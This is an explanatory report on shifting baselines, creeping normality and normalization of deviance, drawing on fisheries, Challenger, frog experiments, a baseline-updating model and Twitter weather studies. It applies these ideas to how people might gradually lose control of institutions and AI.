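# Shifting baselines and the acceptance of gradual loss of control

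## What are shifting baselines, creeping normality and normalization of deviance?

Shifting baselines, creeping normality and normalization of deviance are three ways people come to accept conditions that they, or their predecessors, would once have rejected. In all three, people judge the present against a baseline, the conditions they treat as normal. If the baseline falls as conditions worsen, a large loss can draw little protest. A fisheries scientist, a geographer and a sociologist gave the ideas their best-known forms. Writers on politics and artificial intelligence have since used them to explain how a society might gradually lose control of its institutions or machines.

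For example, charter boats in Key West, Florida, end a trip by hanging the day's largest fish on a board, where passengers pose with them. For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (2009), the marine ecologist Loren McClenachan gathered photographs of these displays from 1956 to 1985, took new ones in 2007, and measured 1,275 fish against the known height of the board. The average weight of a trophy fish fell from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg, as the huge groupers that dominated the early displays gave way to snappers about 34 cm long. The price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 in 2007 money, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Old photographs show decline in predatory fish stocks*.

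Hardly any passenger can have seen all of that decline. In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly (2016) captioned the 1980s photograph "They are still happy and proud". Even the 1956 boards were a poor guide to an untouched reef. Practical Fishkeeping reports that reef sharks had been declining since the 1930s and 1940s, and that commercial boats had fished the large groupers since the 1880s.

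The photographs are good evidence about fish and much weaker evidence about minds. A steady price and a smiling passenger are compatible with ignorance of the past, but also with knowing about it and wanting a day at sea anyway. Some of the change even came from conservation: regulators stopped the catching of goliath grouper in 1990 and Nassau grouper in 1997. (The decline remains when McClenachan leaves the protected species out.)

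### Where the three ideas come from

Pauly named shifting baselines in 1995, in "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". In Mission Blue's interview *Shifting Baselines*, he describes it as a one-page paper that became one of his most cited. He criticized his fellow fisheries scientists for treating the stocks of their early careers as the natural state and measuring later losses from there. Stocks were lower by the time their successors started work, and the successors took that lower level as normal.

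Shifting baselines can hide a large loss. Suppose a stock starts at 100 and loses 30% during each of three scientific careers, falling to 70, then 49, then about 34. Each generation of scientists correctly reports a 30% loss from its own baseline, but the stock has lost about two thirds of its original size.

In shifting baseline syndrome, people judge the present against a recent, worse state instead of an earlier, better one, so they do not see the full decline. Pauly's version involves generational amnesia, in which newcomers never knew the earlier state. Later researchers added personal amnesia, in which people who lived through the earlier state forget it or revise their memory of it. A fixed baseline, which is a record of a past state such as the Key West photographs, protects against both because it does not change as conditions change. Pauly argued from his experience of the field,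 and researchers only later tested whether ordinary people's baselines really shift. His complaint also fits fisheries science less well now, because most modern stock assessments include historical catches or estimate how depleted a stock already was when good data began.

Creeping normality is the acceptance of a large change because it came in small steps. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the idea in his book *Collapse* (2005), after setting it out in a 2003 lecture, *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* The lecture sorts the failures of groups into four stages: a group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try but not succeed. Diamond placed "creeping normalcy", a phrase he credited to politicians, in the second stage.

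In the lecture, Diamond was describing slow trends hidden inside noisy fluctuations, with global warming as his main example. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and a later one four degrees cooler, while the underlying trend is a small fraction of a degree a year. Comparing this year with last year therefore reveals almost nothing about the trend. Only a comparison across decades would reveal it, and over decades people's sense of what is normal shifts too. Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), an outline of the matching chapter of *Collapse*, includes the fluctuations in its definition. Most later users of the phrase "creeping normality" mention only the small steps.

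The usual example of the idea is Easter Island, but the evidence for it is weak. In a 1995 essay, Diamond wondered how the islanders could have cut down their last tree, and suspected that the forest had vanished so slowly, over decades, that there was never a dramatic moment. He had no testimony from the islanders, so this was conjecture about what they noticed. The larger story, that the society wrecked its island and then collapsed, has also become more doubtful. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, published in 2024, used the genomes of 15 ancient islanders to reconstruct population size and rejected a severe crash in the 1600s. That result concerns population and does not change the evidence that the forest was lost.

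Diamond's book also overlaps with Pauly's note, because it discusses generational amnesia under the name "landscape amnesia". Parker (2015), in *Resources by Amber L. Parker*, paraphrases the term as each succeeding generation accepting a degraded environment as the status quo.

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own standard after it repeatedly does no visible harm. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. At NASA the departure was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* recounts that engineers found the damage after flights, applied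 fixes, and watched the shuttle keep returning. In Vaughan's words, quoted in University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance*, the damage "was redefined as an acceptable risk".

The word "deviance" can mislead. Vaughan looked for managers who broke rules, but told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations turned out to be consistent with NASA's rules. The deviance is visible mainly to outsiders. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* quotes a definition from Vaughan in which people within the organisation grow so used to the behaviour that they no longer consider it deviant.

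### How they differ

| | Who holds the standard | What moves it | Do people notice the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting baseline syndrome | A generation, or one person over time | Forgetting, or never having known | No |
| Creeping normality | A public | Small steps, often hidden by noise | Perhaps each step, rarely the total |
| Normalization of deviance | An organisation | Repeated survival without visible harm | Yes, and they excuse it |

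The last column matters most in practice. A fisheries scientist with a shifted baseline can at least correct the mistake if given old catch records. NASA's engineers already had the evidence, since they had inspected the seals and discussed the damage, but their judgement of how much it mattered had changed. Given more evidence of the same kind, they would probably have judged that risk acceptable too.

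Creeping normality is the loosest of the three terms. Diamond meant that people do not perceive the trend, but in everyday use the phrase also covers people who see each step and accept it because it is small. Evidence that people miss a trend does not show that they accept steps they can see. The second meaning is closer to what psychologists call habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they meet it, whether or not its effects have weakened.

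### The frog in slowly heated water

Popular accounts of gradual loss often use the story of a frog that leaps out of boiling water but sits still in water that warms slowly, until it cooks. The story goes back to real experiments. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, searching for the location of the soul, put frogs in water and heated it from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed put, but an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached 25 °C.

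Other experimenters then heated more slowly and reported the opposite. In 1872, Heinzmann heated the water from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes, and the normal frog reportedly did not try to leave. In two trials in 1875, Carl Fratscher warmed unharmed frogs, two-thirds under water, by 16 to 18 degrees over roughly two and a quarter hours. Both frogs stayed until they stopped breathing. In a third trial, Fratscher enlarged the flame partway through, which warmed the water by three degrees in five minutes, and the frog became agitated and tried to get out. William Sedgwick reviewed the work in 1888 and concluded that the different heating rates explained the contradiction.

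Modern zoologists call the story false. That is certainly true of the half about boiling water, because a frog dropped into boiling water dies. But their usual evidence on slow heating is less direct than it sounds. Victor Hutchison, who called the legend "entirely incorrect", cited experiments that warm the water by about 1 °C a minute, seven or eight times as fast as Fratscher did.

A Brazilian study used heating rates closer to the slow end. In *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use*, Díaz-Ricaurte, Serrano and colleagues (2020) put 34 intact frogs of two species, one at a time, into a dry metal box that warmed gradually and had a movable lid so that the frog could easily leave. The frogs left at an average body temperature of 30.2 °C in one species and 32.7 °C in the other, and all of them survived. The paper gives average heating rates of 0.07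 and 0.12 °C a minute, but its starting temperatures and durations imply rates nearer 0.16 and 0.24. Fratscher's rate was about 0.13, so the comparison is reasonably close either way.

Other work suggests that the rate of warming may matter little. *Heat-Induced Hatching* (2025) cites an experiment in which juvenile bullfrogs that warmed faster did not leave the container at a different temperature, although all the rates were faster than Fratscher's. Dehydration mattered more, and 8 of the 15 severely dehydrated bullfrogs died without leaving.

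So a healthy, intact frog generally leaves if it has a way out. Fratscher's results remain unexplained, though differences in species, or between water and a dry box, might account for them. Either way, the frog is a bad model for a shifting baseline. In the modern experiments it leaves when its body reaches a certain temperature, more or less regardless of how it got there. That is closer to a fixed standard than a moving one. Only studies of people can show whether they have anything comparable.

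### Control and acquiescence

The rest of this report is mostly about loss of control, where control means people's ability to set, check and reverse what institutions and machines do on their behalf. For example, if a town uses software to decide who receives housing benefit, residents have control if they or their representatives can choose the rules the software applies, find out how it reached a decision, and overturn the decision or drop the software. They can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. The council might still have the legal right to switch the software off years after the last clerk who could do the work by hand has retired, so its formal powers would not show that it had lost the staff to replace the software.

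Democratic backsliding is the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. Such a government may keep holding elections while it fills the courts with loyalists, pressures broadcasters and rewrites the electoral rules. Citizens lose much of their power to check the government or remove it.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI replaces them. Each replacement could look sensible to whoever makes it, and the loss requires no machine revolt or single disastrous decision.

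Both cases raise the question of why people acquiesce, meaning that they fail to resist a change, whatever the reason. Observers tend to infer the reason from the lack of protest, but several reasons are consistent with it. At the Key West dock, passengers who buy the same ticket may differ in what they know and how they feel about the loss. A first-time visitor in 2007 may think a two-kilogram fish is a fine trophy because it is the biggest one on the board, without noticing any loss. An old regular may remember the giant groupers, and may have complained about their disappearance in the 1980s but since stopped minding. Another passenger may know the whole history and pay gladly, because the price is fair for a day out, or because the missing goliath groupers are alive on the reef under a ban that the passenger supports.

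Different evidence distinguishes these people. Those who have not noticed the loss will describe the past wrongly, and an old photograph should surprise them. Those who have noticed but no longer object can describe the past accurately, but they react less to a new loss than they did to an equal one years ago. Those who accept the loss for good reasons, because it brings some benefit, should become much less accepting if that benefit disappears.

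It is hard to tell whether people have accepted a change for good reasons or have only stopped objecting, because people who have grown used to something can usually give reasons for it and usually believe them, as NASA's engineers did. One workable test is whether the same reasons would have persuaded the same people at the start, if they had seen the whole change instead of just the next small piece of it.

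Some people fail to resist a change they have not accepted. Diamond treats this as a separate stage of failure, in which a society perceives a problem but leaves it alone because the few who gain from it are highly motivated, while the many who lose would each get little from a fight. A citizen who hates seeing the courts weaken but stays at home because one more protester would change nothing has acquiesced without getting used to the change. It would be a mistake to count that citizen as evidence of habituation, but researchers cannot tell the difference from a survey that records only who protested.

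## How fast can conditions worsen before people object?

People whose baseline follows conditions downward may object to a fast decline but tolerate a slow one, even if the slow one takes away more in the end. A simple model gives a precise limit on how fast conditions can worsen before people object. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its parameters for loss of control.

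### A baseline that moves

Suppose an index measures how much control residents have over the software that decides their housing benefit, from 100 (they can set, check and reverse everything it does) down to 0. The model has two rules:

- Each year, people's baseline moves a fraction *a* of the way towards conditions as they stood the year before.
- People object in any year when conditions are more than a threshold *T* below the baseline.

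In this example, *a* is 0.2, *T* is 15 points, and the index starts to fall by 2 points a year. In year 1 it drops to 98 while the baseline is still 100, so people feel a gap of 2. In year 2 the baseline moves a fifth of the way towards 98, reaching 99.6, and the index drops to 96, so the gap is 3.6. In year 3 the gap is 4.88. It keeps growing, but by less each year, because the baseline moves further when the gap is larger.

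With a decline of *r* points a year, the rule is:

new gap = (1 − *a*) × old gap + *r*

The gap stops growing once the baseline falls as fast as conditions do. This happens when *a* × gap = *r*, so the gap settles at *r*/*a*. After *t* years it is (*r*/*a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*t*), which approaches *r*/*a* from below. People therefore object only if *r*/*a* is more than *T*, which means the decline must be faster than *a* × *T*. Here that limit is 0.2 × 15, or 3 points a year.

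A more intuitive argument gives the same result. The baseline is a weighted average of past conditions in which recent years count most, and the average age of those conditions is 1/*a*, here five years. In a long, steady decline, people are in effect comparing the present with five years ago, so they feel five years' worth of losses however long the decline has lasted.

| Decline per year | Gap settles at | First objection | Points lost by then |
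|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | Never | – |
| 3 points | 15 | Never | – |
| 3.1 points | 15.5 | Year 16 | about 50 |
| 4 points | 20 | Year 7 | 28 |
| 5 points | 25 | Year 5 | 25 |

If the index falls 2 points a year, residents lose 80 points over 40 years without objecting. The index ends at 20, but their baseline for what is normal has fallen to 30, so they feel only 10 points worse off. If the index falls 4 points a year, they object in year 7, after losing 28 points. At a rate just above the fastest decline they accept, they object only after losing half of their control.

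In this model, people stop objecting once conditions stop getting worse, even if nothing has been restored. They object at once to a single drop of 20 points, but the gap shrinks to 16 the next year and 12.8 the year after. It is then back under 15, so whoever imposed the drop only has to wait two years for the objections to end. Similarly, if the steady 4-point decline halts in year 7, as soon as people complain, the gap is under 13 a year later. Nobody is objecting by then, and the 28 lost points are never recovered.

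Conditions can also worsen further before people object if the decline is steady than if it comes in occasional large cuts. A steady decline of 2.5 points a year never provokes objection, but when the same decline comes as a 10-point cut every four years, people object at the third cut.

### People who never knew the earlier state

So far we have considered personal amnesia, in which each person's baseline moves. Generational amnesia can occur even if no one's baseline moves, because newcomers start with a lower one. To compare the two, suppose that people always keep the baseline they had on entry, stay for 40 years, and enter in equal numbers each year.

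If conditions fall by 2 points a year, anyone who has been there longer than 7.5 years sees a gap above 15 points. That is about four in five people (32.5 of the 40 years' worth of entrants). They would object from year 8, when conditions have fallen by 16 points, whereas nobody ever objects to the same decline when baselines move.

Turnover at this pace can hide a decline from everyone only if conditions worsen by no more than 15 points in 40 years, or 0.375 points a year. That is an eighth of the speed that a moving baseline can hide, and at that rate an 80-point loss would take more than two centuries. Generational amnesia is therefore a plausible explanation for a loss spread over a century or so, like that of the Key West groupers. It can't explain why people don't object to a decline that takes only a decade, because three-quarters of the people present at the end were also there at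 the start.

Organisations are different because their staff turn over much faster than generations do. The median American employee had been with their employer for 4.1 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) reports medians of 3.9 years in the private sector and 5.6 in the public sector. At 2 points a year, the median employee has seen a loss of only about 8 points.

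High turnover can produce the same moving baseline even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a fifth of the staff leave each year, regardless of how long they have been there, and their replacements take the conditions they find as normal. The average baseline across the staff then moves a fifth of the way towards current conditions each year, as in the original model with *a* = 0.2. A fifth is realistic, since 20.6% of workers had been with their employer for a year or less, according to EconoTimes.

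Turnover does not have quite the same effect as a shift in people's own baselines, though. When people's own baselines shift, nobody feels the whole loss. With turnover, the average employee feels little of it, but a minority can still describe how things used to be, if anyone asks them. That minority is larger than a simple calculation implies. If a fifth of staff left at random each year, only about 11% would have ten years' service, but the real share among American workers aged 25 and over is 30%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer*.

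### Where the rules come from

The psychologist Harry Helson used the term "adaptation level" for the level of a stimulus that feels neutral. He began with colour vision in the 1930s, and his theory later spread to the rest of psychology and then to economics, as Edwards (2018) recounts in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*. Helson took the adaptation level to be the average of the stimuli a person has met before, so how good or bad the present feels depends on how far it is from that average.

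Under Helson's own formula, people would eventually object even to a slow decline. The formula is a plain average, which gives old years as much weight as recent ones, so it lags further behind current conditions each year. At a decline of 2 points a year, the gap would pass 15 points by year 15 at the latest. "Never" appears in the table only because the model gives older years progressively less weight.

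*Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) points out that Helson's theory makes no distinction between a fancy dinner last week and one last year. It describes the updating rule used here as a widely used alternative, and illustrates it with a week of encyclopedia sales and *a* = 0.5. Selling five sets feels good on Tuesday, after a long run of threes, but disappointing on Friday, because selling twelve on Wednesday has raised the adaptation level to six.

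The work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also centers on the idea that people feel changes from a reference point more than absolute levels. In their account, losses weigh more than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) argued in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* that moving the reference point often reverses what people prefer. Residents at 100 might refuse to give up control for faster benefit decisions, but once they were used to 60 and to the speed, they might refuse to give up the speed to get the control back.

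The threshold *T* resembles a just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can reliably detect. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that this difference is roughly a constant proportion of the starting level, so people notice a small weight added to a light load but miss it when the load is heavy. If *T* were 15% of the baseline instead of a fixed 15 points, the 2-point decline would provoke objection in year 22, because the same gap becomes a larger share of the baseline as the baseline falls. A yearly decline of 2% of the remaining level would still not provoke objection. The comparison is limited because people can detect a loss long before they mind it enough to object.

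That difference also separates a moving baseline from habituation. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in the adaptation level, which leaves people sensitive to new changes, from desensitization, which dulls their response to changes in general. In their example of a shift, a prisoner who has got used to a seven-foot cell now cares a good deal about moving to a nine-foot one, though the difference seemed trivial on arrival. In the model, desensitization would raise *T*. Raising it from 15 to 25 lifts the speed limit from 3 points a year to 5, even if everyone remembers the past perfectly.

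### How quickly do baselines move?

The model's conclusions depend heavily on *a*, which seems to vary a lot between domains. The value of 0.2 is in line with one careful measurement. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* that Americans judge the weather against that of two to eight years earlier.

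For income the adjustment looks much faster. The economist Bernard van Praag asked people what income they would call sufficient. In British data that Frederick and Loewenstein cite, this year's income had a weight of 0.75 in the answer, last year's 0.16 and next year's 0.09. With those weights, the gap in a steady decline would be just 7% of one year's loss, so hardly any steady fall in income would register. (What people call sufficient may be a poor guide to what they would protest about.)

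At the other extreme, some baselines barely move. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study in which people living near a new highway were as irritated by the noise sixteen months after it opened as they had been after four. The share who expected never to adjust rose from 30% to 52%. They also found less evidence of adaptation to progressive diseases such as multiple sclerosis than to stable disabilities such as paraplegia. They suggest that patients may well be adapting, but more slowly than the disease progresses, as we would expect from the model when *r* is large compared with *a*.

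Baselines may also move more slowly for losses than for gains. *Reference Point Adaptation* reports questionnaires in which people's reference point for a stock price shifted more after a gain than after an equal loss. If *a* were 0.1 for losses, people would object to the 2-point decline after all, in year 14. So evidence of how quickly people get used to good things, such as a pay rise, probably overstates how quickly they would get used to losing control.

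### What the model leaves out

Year-to-year fluctuations in real conditions can hide a trend, as Diamond argued, but they also produce years bad enough to push people over the threshold. If random swings with a standard deviation of 5 points are added to the 2-point decline, the gap exceeds 15 points in about one year in six. Without the decline, that would happen about once in 450 years. A slow decline with such swings would therefore cause occasional bursts of protest, but people might well blame the bad year each time and calm down when the next year is better.

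The model also leaves out written records. People who judged only by a record of the starting point would object to the 2-point decline in year 8. If the record counts for a quarter of their judgement and the moving baseline for the rest, they object in year 16. If they give the record any weight, the gap between current conditions and the standard they judge by keeps growing. Adding up the steps has the same effect, because a running total also shows how far conditions have fallen since the start. The model's most alarming result therefore depends on everyone ignoring the past beyond what is already in their baseline.

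Some people keep an old standard without such help. Frederick and Loewenstein mention the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution and apparently felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing what they had with what they had once owned. A person may also hold several reference points and switch between them. In *Reference dependence*, Collins lists the status quo, past consumption, goals and recent expectations as possible reference points. Expectations could make people more or less likely to object. Voters who were promised improvement may object even though nothing has got worse, and people who foresee a decline may not feel it as a loss when it arrives.

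Finally, losses often come with gains. Suppose the housing software takes away 4 points of control a year but makes decisions faster, and residents value the extra speed at 1.5 points a year. The net decline is 2.5 points a year, below the limit, so nobody objects. An observer who measured only control would expect protest in year 7 and, seeing none, might wrongly conclude that residents had stopped caring.

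A baseline can also move for a benign reason. *Maintaining human wellbeing as socio-environmental systems undergo regime shifts* (2023) applies the same updating rule to the environment that people are best adapted to. Catching up then makes people better off, because they get more out of conditions that suit them. Likewise, residents who stop minding that they can't overturn the software's decisions may have found another way to protect themselves, such as a good advice centre, or they may just have lowered their standard, and the same equation describes both cases.

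## Do people lose track of how good conditions used to be?

Much of the evidence that baselines shift comes from fishers, who watch one resource closely for decades. In 2005, researchers published what they believed was the first quantitative test. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

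The lists of depleted species are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who has fished for 50 years has had more time to see species disappear than someone who has fished for ten, so a young fisher with a short list may be describing their own experience accurately. Stronger evidence is that few young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had ever been productive, even though people who remembered both were still alive. The researchers suggested that this helps explain why society tolerates the gradual loss of wildlife, but they measured only what fishers knew, so they had no direct evidence about tolerance.

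### Forgetting a seven-metre fish

*Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities and Local Memory* (Turvey, Barrett and colleagues, 2010) found that people can forget even very large animals within a generation. In 2008 the team interviewed 599 people in 27 fishing communities along the Yangtze in China. They asked about the baiji (a river dolphin) and the Yangtze paddlefish, which may have grown to seven metres. Both had probably died out. Over 70% of people under 40 had never heard of the paddlefish, although the interviewers offered photographs, local names and descriptions. Turvey told Mongabay (*Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten*, 2010) that old fishermen would explain how to catch a paddlefish while a man of 30 or 40, sitting a couple of metres away, had no idea what they were talking about.

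In the whole sample, 90% of people had heard of the baiji and 66% had heard of the paddlefish, even though the two animals had disappeared at about the same time. Turvey, Risley and colleagues (2012), in *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems*, used the same interviews to date people's last sightings. The most common year for a last sighting was 1974 for the paddlefish and 1982 for the baiji, and the two declines did not differ significantly in rate or timing. Someone aged 40 in 2008 would have been 6 in 1974 and 14 in 1982, so few people under 40 can have known either animal well.

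People probably remembered the baiji longer than the paddlefish because they kept talking about it. The baiji featured in local myths and later in conservation campaigns, while the paddlefish received hardly any publicity, which Mongabay suggests is why people forgot the fish sooner. If so, a baseline is lost only when newcomers arrive and the people who remember it stop passing it on.

The young fishers on the Yangtze had lost track of particular species, but they knew that conditions on the river were bad and disliked them. According to Mongabay, Turvey and colleagues found that people of all ages were strongly aware of the river's decline, and over 90% of the fishermen did not want their children to take up fishing. A survey limited to paddlefish would have missed this.

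### Which cases pass a stricter test?

An old fisher who says that catches were better 50 years ago may be right or may just be nostalgic. To address this problem, the conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed in 2009 that anyone claiming to have found shifting baseline syndrome should first show that the environment really changed and that differences in what people perceive match that change. With generational amnesia, older people should describe the past more accurately than younger people do, and with personal amnesia, people should misremember conditions they lived through.

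The Yangtze case qualifies as an example of generational amnesia. Evidence from outside the interviews shows real change. A 2006 survey found no baiji, and the fishery for Reeves' shad, once one of the river's most important, closed in 1987. The dates of last sightings don't count as independent evidence because they come from the interviews. Older people were more likely to recognise that the shad had declined.

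The Gulf of California case probably passes this test too. The best-day catches come from fishers' memories, and people exaggerate their catches, but they would have to exaggerate a lot to produce a factor of 25. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* also reports that older fishers there perceived a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did. This comparison is fairer because both groups were judging the same period.

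At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of older beach-seine fishers recognised that one species of shark was overexploited, while beginners believed that it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. The beginners took the current scarcity as normal, which is very close to what Pauly described. The case counts as an example of a shifting baseline if the scientific data confirm that this species declined.

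British birds make a cleaner test because good records of their past numbers exist. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used large online questionnaires about ten species and reported evidence of the syndrome. It was also the first empirical study of how the syndrome affects which species the public thinks need conservation.

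Many other claimed cases of shifting baselines don't show that people have forgotten earlier conditions. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* reviewed 84 articles on people's use of plants and found some evidence of the syndrome in 54% of them. But that evidence was usually anecdotal, such as a report from eastern Uganda that some plants had become scarce. Such a report shows that somebody still remembers when the plants were common, which is almost the opposite of a shifted baseline.

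### How strong is the evidence overall?

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the first systematic review of whether younger people have lower environmental baselines. It covers 73 studies with 77 measures of perception. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in 9, while 13 were unclear. The review's headline figure of 86% excludes the unclear results, and including them lowers it to 71%.

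The pattern is strongest for fisheries and other depleted resources, where 22 of 23 measures showed it. For climate change, 24 of 42 measures showed it and 11 were unclear. Soga and Gaston suggest that publication bias may explain part of the gap, because fisheries researchers often set out to find age differences and may not have published studies that found none.

The review can't show how large the differences are, because it counts only the direction of each measure, regardless of its size or statistical significance. The studies scored an average of 2 out of 5 for quality, and about four-fifths of the measures covered fishers, farmers and others in primary industries. Most studies also lacked detailed data on past conditions, so they would not pass Papworth's test as they stand. Soga and Gaston reply that almost all the studies took place where the environment is getting worse. That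 makes it unlikely that older people invented the decline, but they may still have overstated it.

A more serious problem is that many of the studies measured how much change people perceived, rather than what they considered normal. As in the Gulf of California, younger people may report less change because they have lived through less of it. The review therefore provides good evidence that knowledge of the past differs by age, but weaker evidence that younger people wrongly treat the present as normal.

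Every study in the review also compared people of different ages at one point in time, rather than following the same people as conditions changed. The field evidence is therefore mostly about generational amnesia, whereas the moving-baseline model depends on personal amnesia.

Professionals may be less likely than the public to lose track of past conditions. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of 44 people who manage or monitor British birds, notes that earlier case studies suggested the syndrome may not occur in conservation management. This might be because managers with access to old counts don't have to rely on memory.

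Written records do not always provide a fixed baseline, though. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions in Chinese archives of how wet or dry each year was from 1470 to 1900 with tree rings from the same region, which do not depend on human perception. The two agreed slightly better when the researchers measured each year's tree-ring value against the previous few decades instead of the whole period. Agreement was usually closest with a window of 20 to 40 years, or about a generation, which suggests that the people who wrote the records judged severity by what they had lived through.

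The improvement was small. Over the whole period, the rank correlation between archives and tree rings was 0.19, and the best window raised it by about 5%, to 0.20. Averaged across two-century stretches, the gain was about 20%. The tree-ring series is also only a rough guide to rainfall, since its correlation with twentieth-century measurements was 0.35. The result is therefore suggestive at best, but it is a useful warning that archived judgements such as "severe drought", unlike rain gauge readings, can depend on a baseline that shifts over time.

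### When people stop remarking on the weather

Moore and colleagues produced the best evidence that baselines move within a few years. They collected 2.18 billion tweets from 12.8 million users in the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted tweets containing weather words and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week.

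Local climates had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. Early March might have warmed by two degrees in one county and hardly at all in another. This let the team test whether people remarked less on the same unusual temperature where they had experienced it in recent years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users. They also controlled for lasting differences between counties, regional seasons and anything that changed across the whole country from year to year.

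People remarked most on cold spells in cold weeks and hot spells in hot, humid weeks. But they remarked less as the unusual temperatures recurred. In cold weeks, a temperature 3 °C below the old average was no longer remarkable in places that had experienced it for more than five years in a row. Remarks on heat seemed to decline even faster, although the estimates were less precise.

The team then worked out which past years people were comparing the present with. For each earlier year, they estimated how far an unusual temperature back then cancelled out people's reaction to the same temperature now. Only the years from two to eight years back had this effect, so they defined the baseline as a weighted average:

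baseline = *w*₂ × (temperature 2 years ago) + … + *w*₈ × (temperature 8 years ago)

Each weight is that year's share of the total cancelling effect. The years from two to four years back had the most influence.

People might have remarked less on hot weeks because they had bought air conditioners or changed their routines, so the heat did them less harm. To check, Moore and colleagues measured people's mood from the balance of positive and negative language in tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made this language more negative. If people had adapted, this effect should have faded along with the remarks, but it was still there after five to ten years of continuous exposure.

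People had therefore habituated without adapting. UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather* quotes the lead author as saying that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it". People in counties that had recently warmed remarked less on heat but more on cold, as we would expect if their baseline had moved. If they had just lost interest in the weather, they would have remarked less on both.

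The mood result is less certain than the result about remarks. The team found no evidence of adaptation, but this does not show that none took place, and counting positive and negative words is a crude way to measure mood. The effect of heat on remarks was also smaller and much less certain when the sample included drier places. Moore and colleagues suggest that this may be because humidity makes heat more uncomfortable, or because air conditioning is common in hot states such as Texas and Arizona. The second explanation would mean that some people had adapted to heat by using air conditioning.

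No one seems to have directly replicated the study, but related work supports parts of it. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicides and emergency visits that also found no adaptation to rising temperatures. By contrast, *Adaptation cannot keep pace with projected temperature increase* uses a model in which people can adapt, because the effect of a 30 °C day on well-being depends on earlier temperatures. However, they adapt too slowly to keep up with projected warming.

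### What the projection to 2100 assumes

Moore and colleagues also applied their moving baseline to 40 runs of a climate model for the rest of the century. The United States becomes much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but under the moving baseline the average year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and 26% of years are cooler.

As in the moving-baseline model, people feel only a few years' worth of change. If the country warms by 0.5 °C per decade and people judge the weather against a baseline that is on average four years old, a typical year will feel only 0.2 °C too warm, a difference that ordinary variation will easily hide.

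The projection assumes a scenario with very high emissions, which makes the result more striking, because slower warming would be even harder to notice. It also assumes that baselines will keep moving at the speed the team estimated from cold weeks in 2014–2016. That is a big extrapolation, since the century's hottest temperatures will be outside the range of the data, and people may react differently once heat becomes physically dangerous. The projection covers only average temperatures and what people notice for themselves, not fires, floods, or what people learn from the news.

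People do seem to notice sudden events. *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (Torricelli, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2023) studied 18 major hurricanes and found that mentions of climate change in the affected regions rose by 80% on average afterwards, and by up to 200% for the largest storms. It did not test whether a region's fifth hurricane draws less comment than its first. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that record-breaking days matter most to people's sense of how hot it has been. A record is a kind of fixed baseline, and forecasters announce when it is broken.

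### Does silence mean acceptance?

The number of posts about the weather is a poor measure of concern about climate change. People may stop mentioning a hot week because it no longer seems unusual or because they have nothing new to say about it, and they may still be as worried as before.

Gallup polls show that Americans' concern did not fade over these years. The share who worry "a great deal" about global warming was 25% in 2011, 37% in 2016 and 45% in 2017. It has mostly stayed above 40% since, and was 44% in March 2026, according to *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The share who expect warming to threaten their way of life in their lifetime rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2026.

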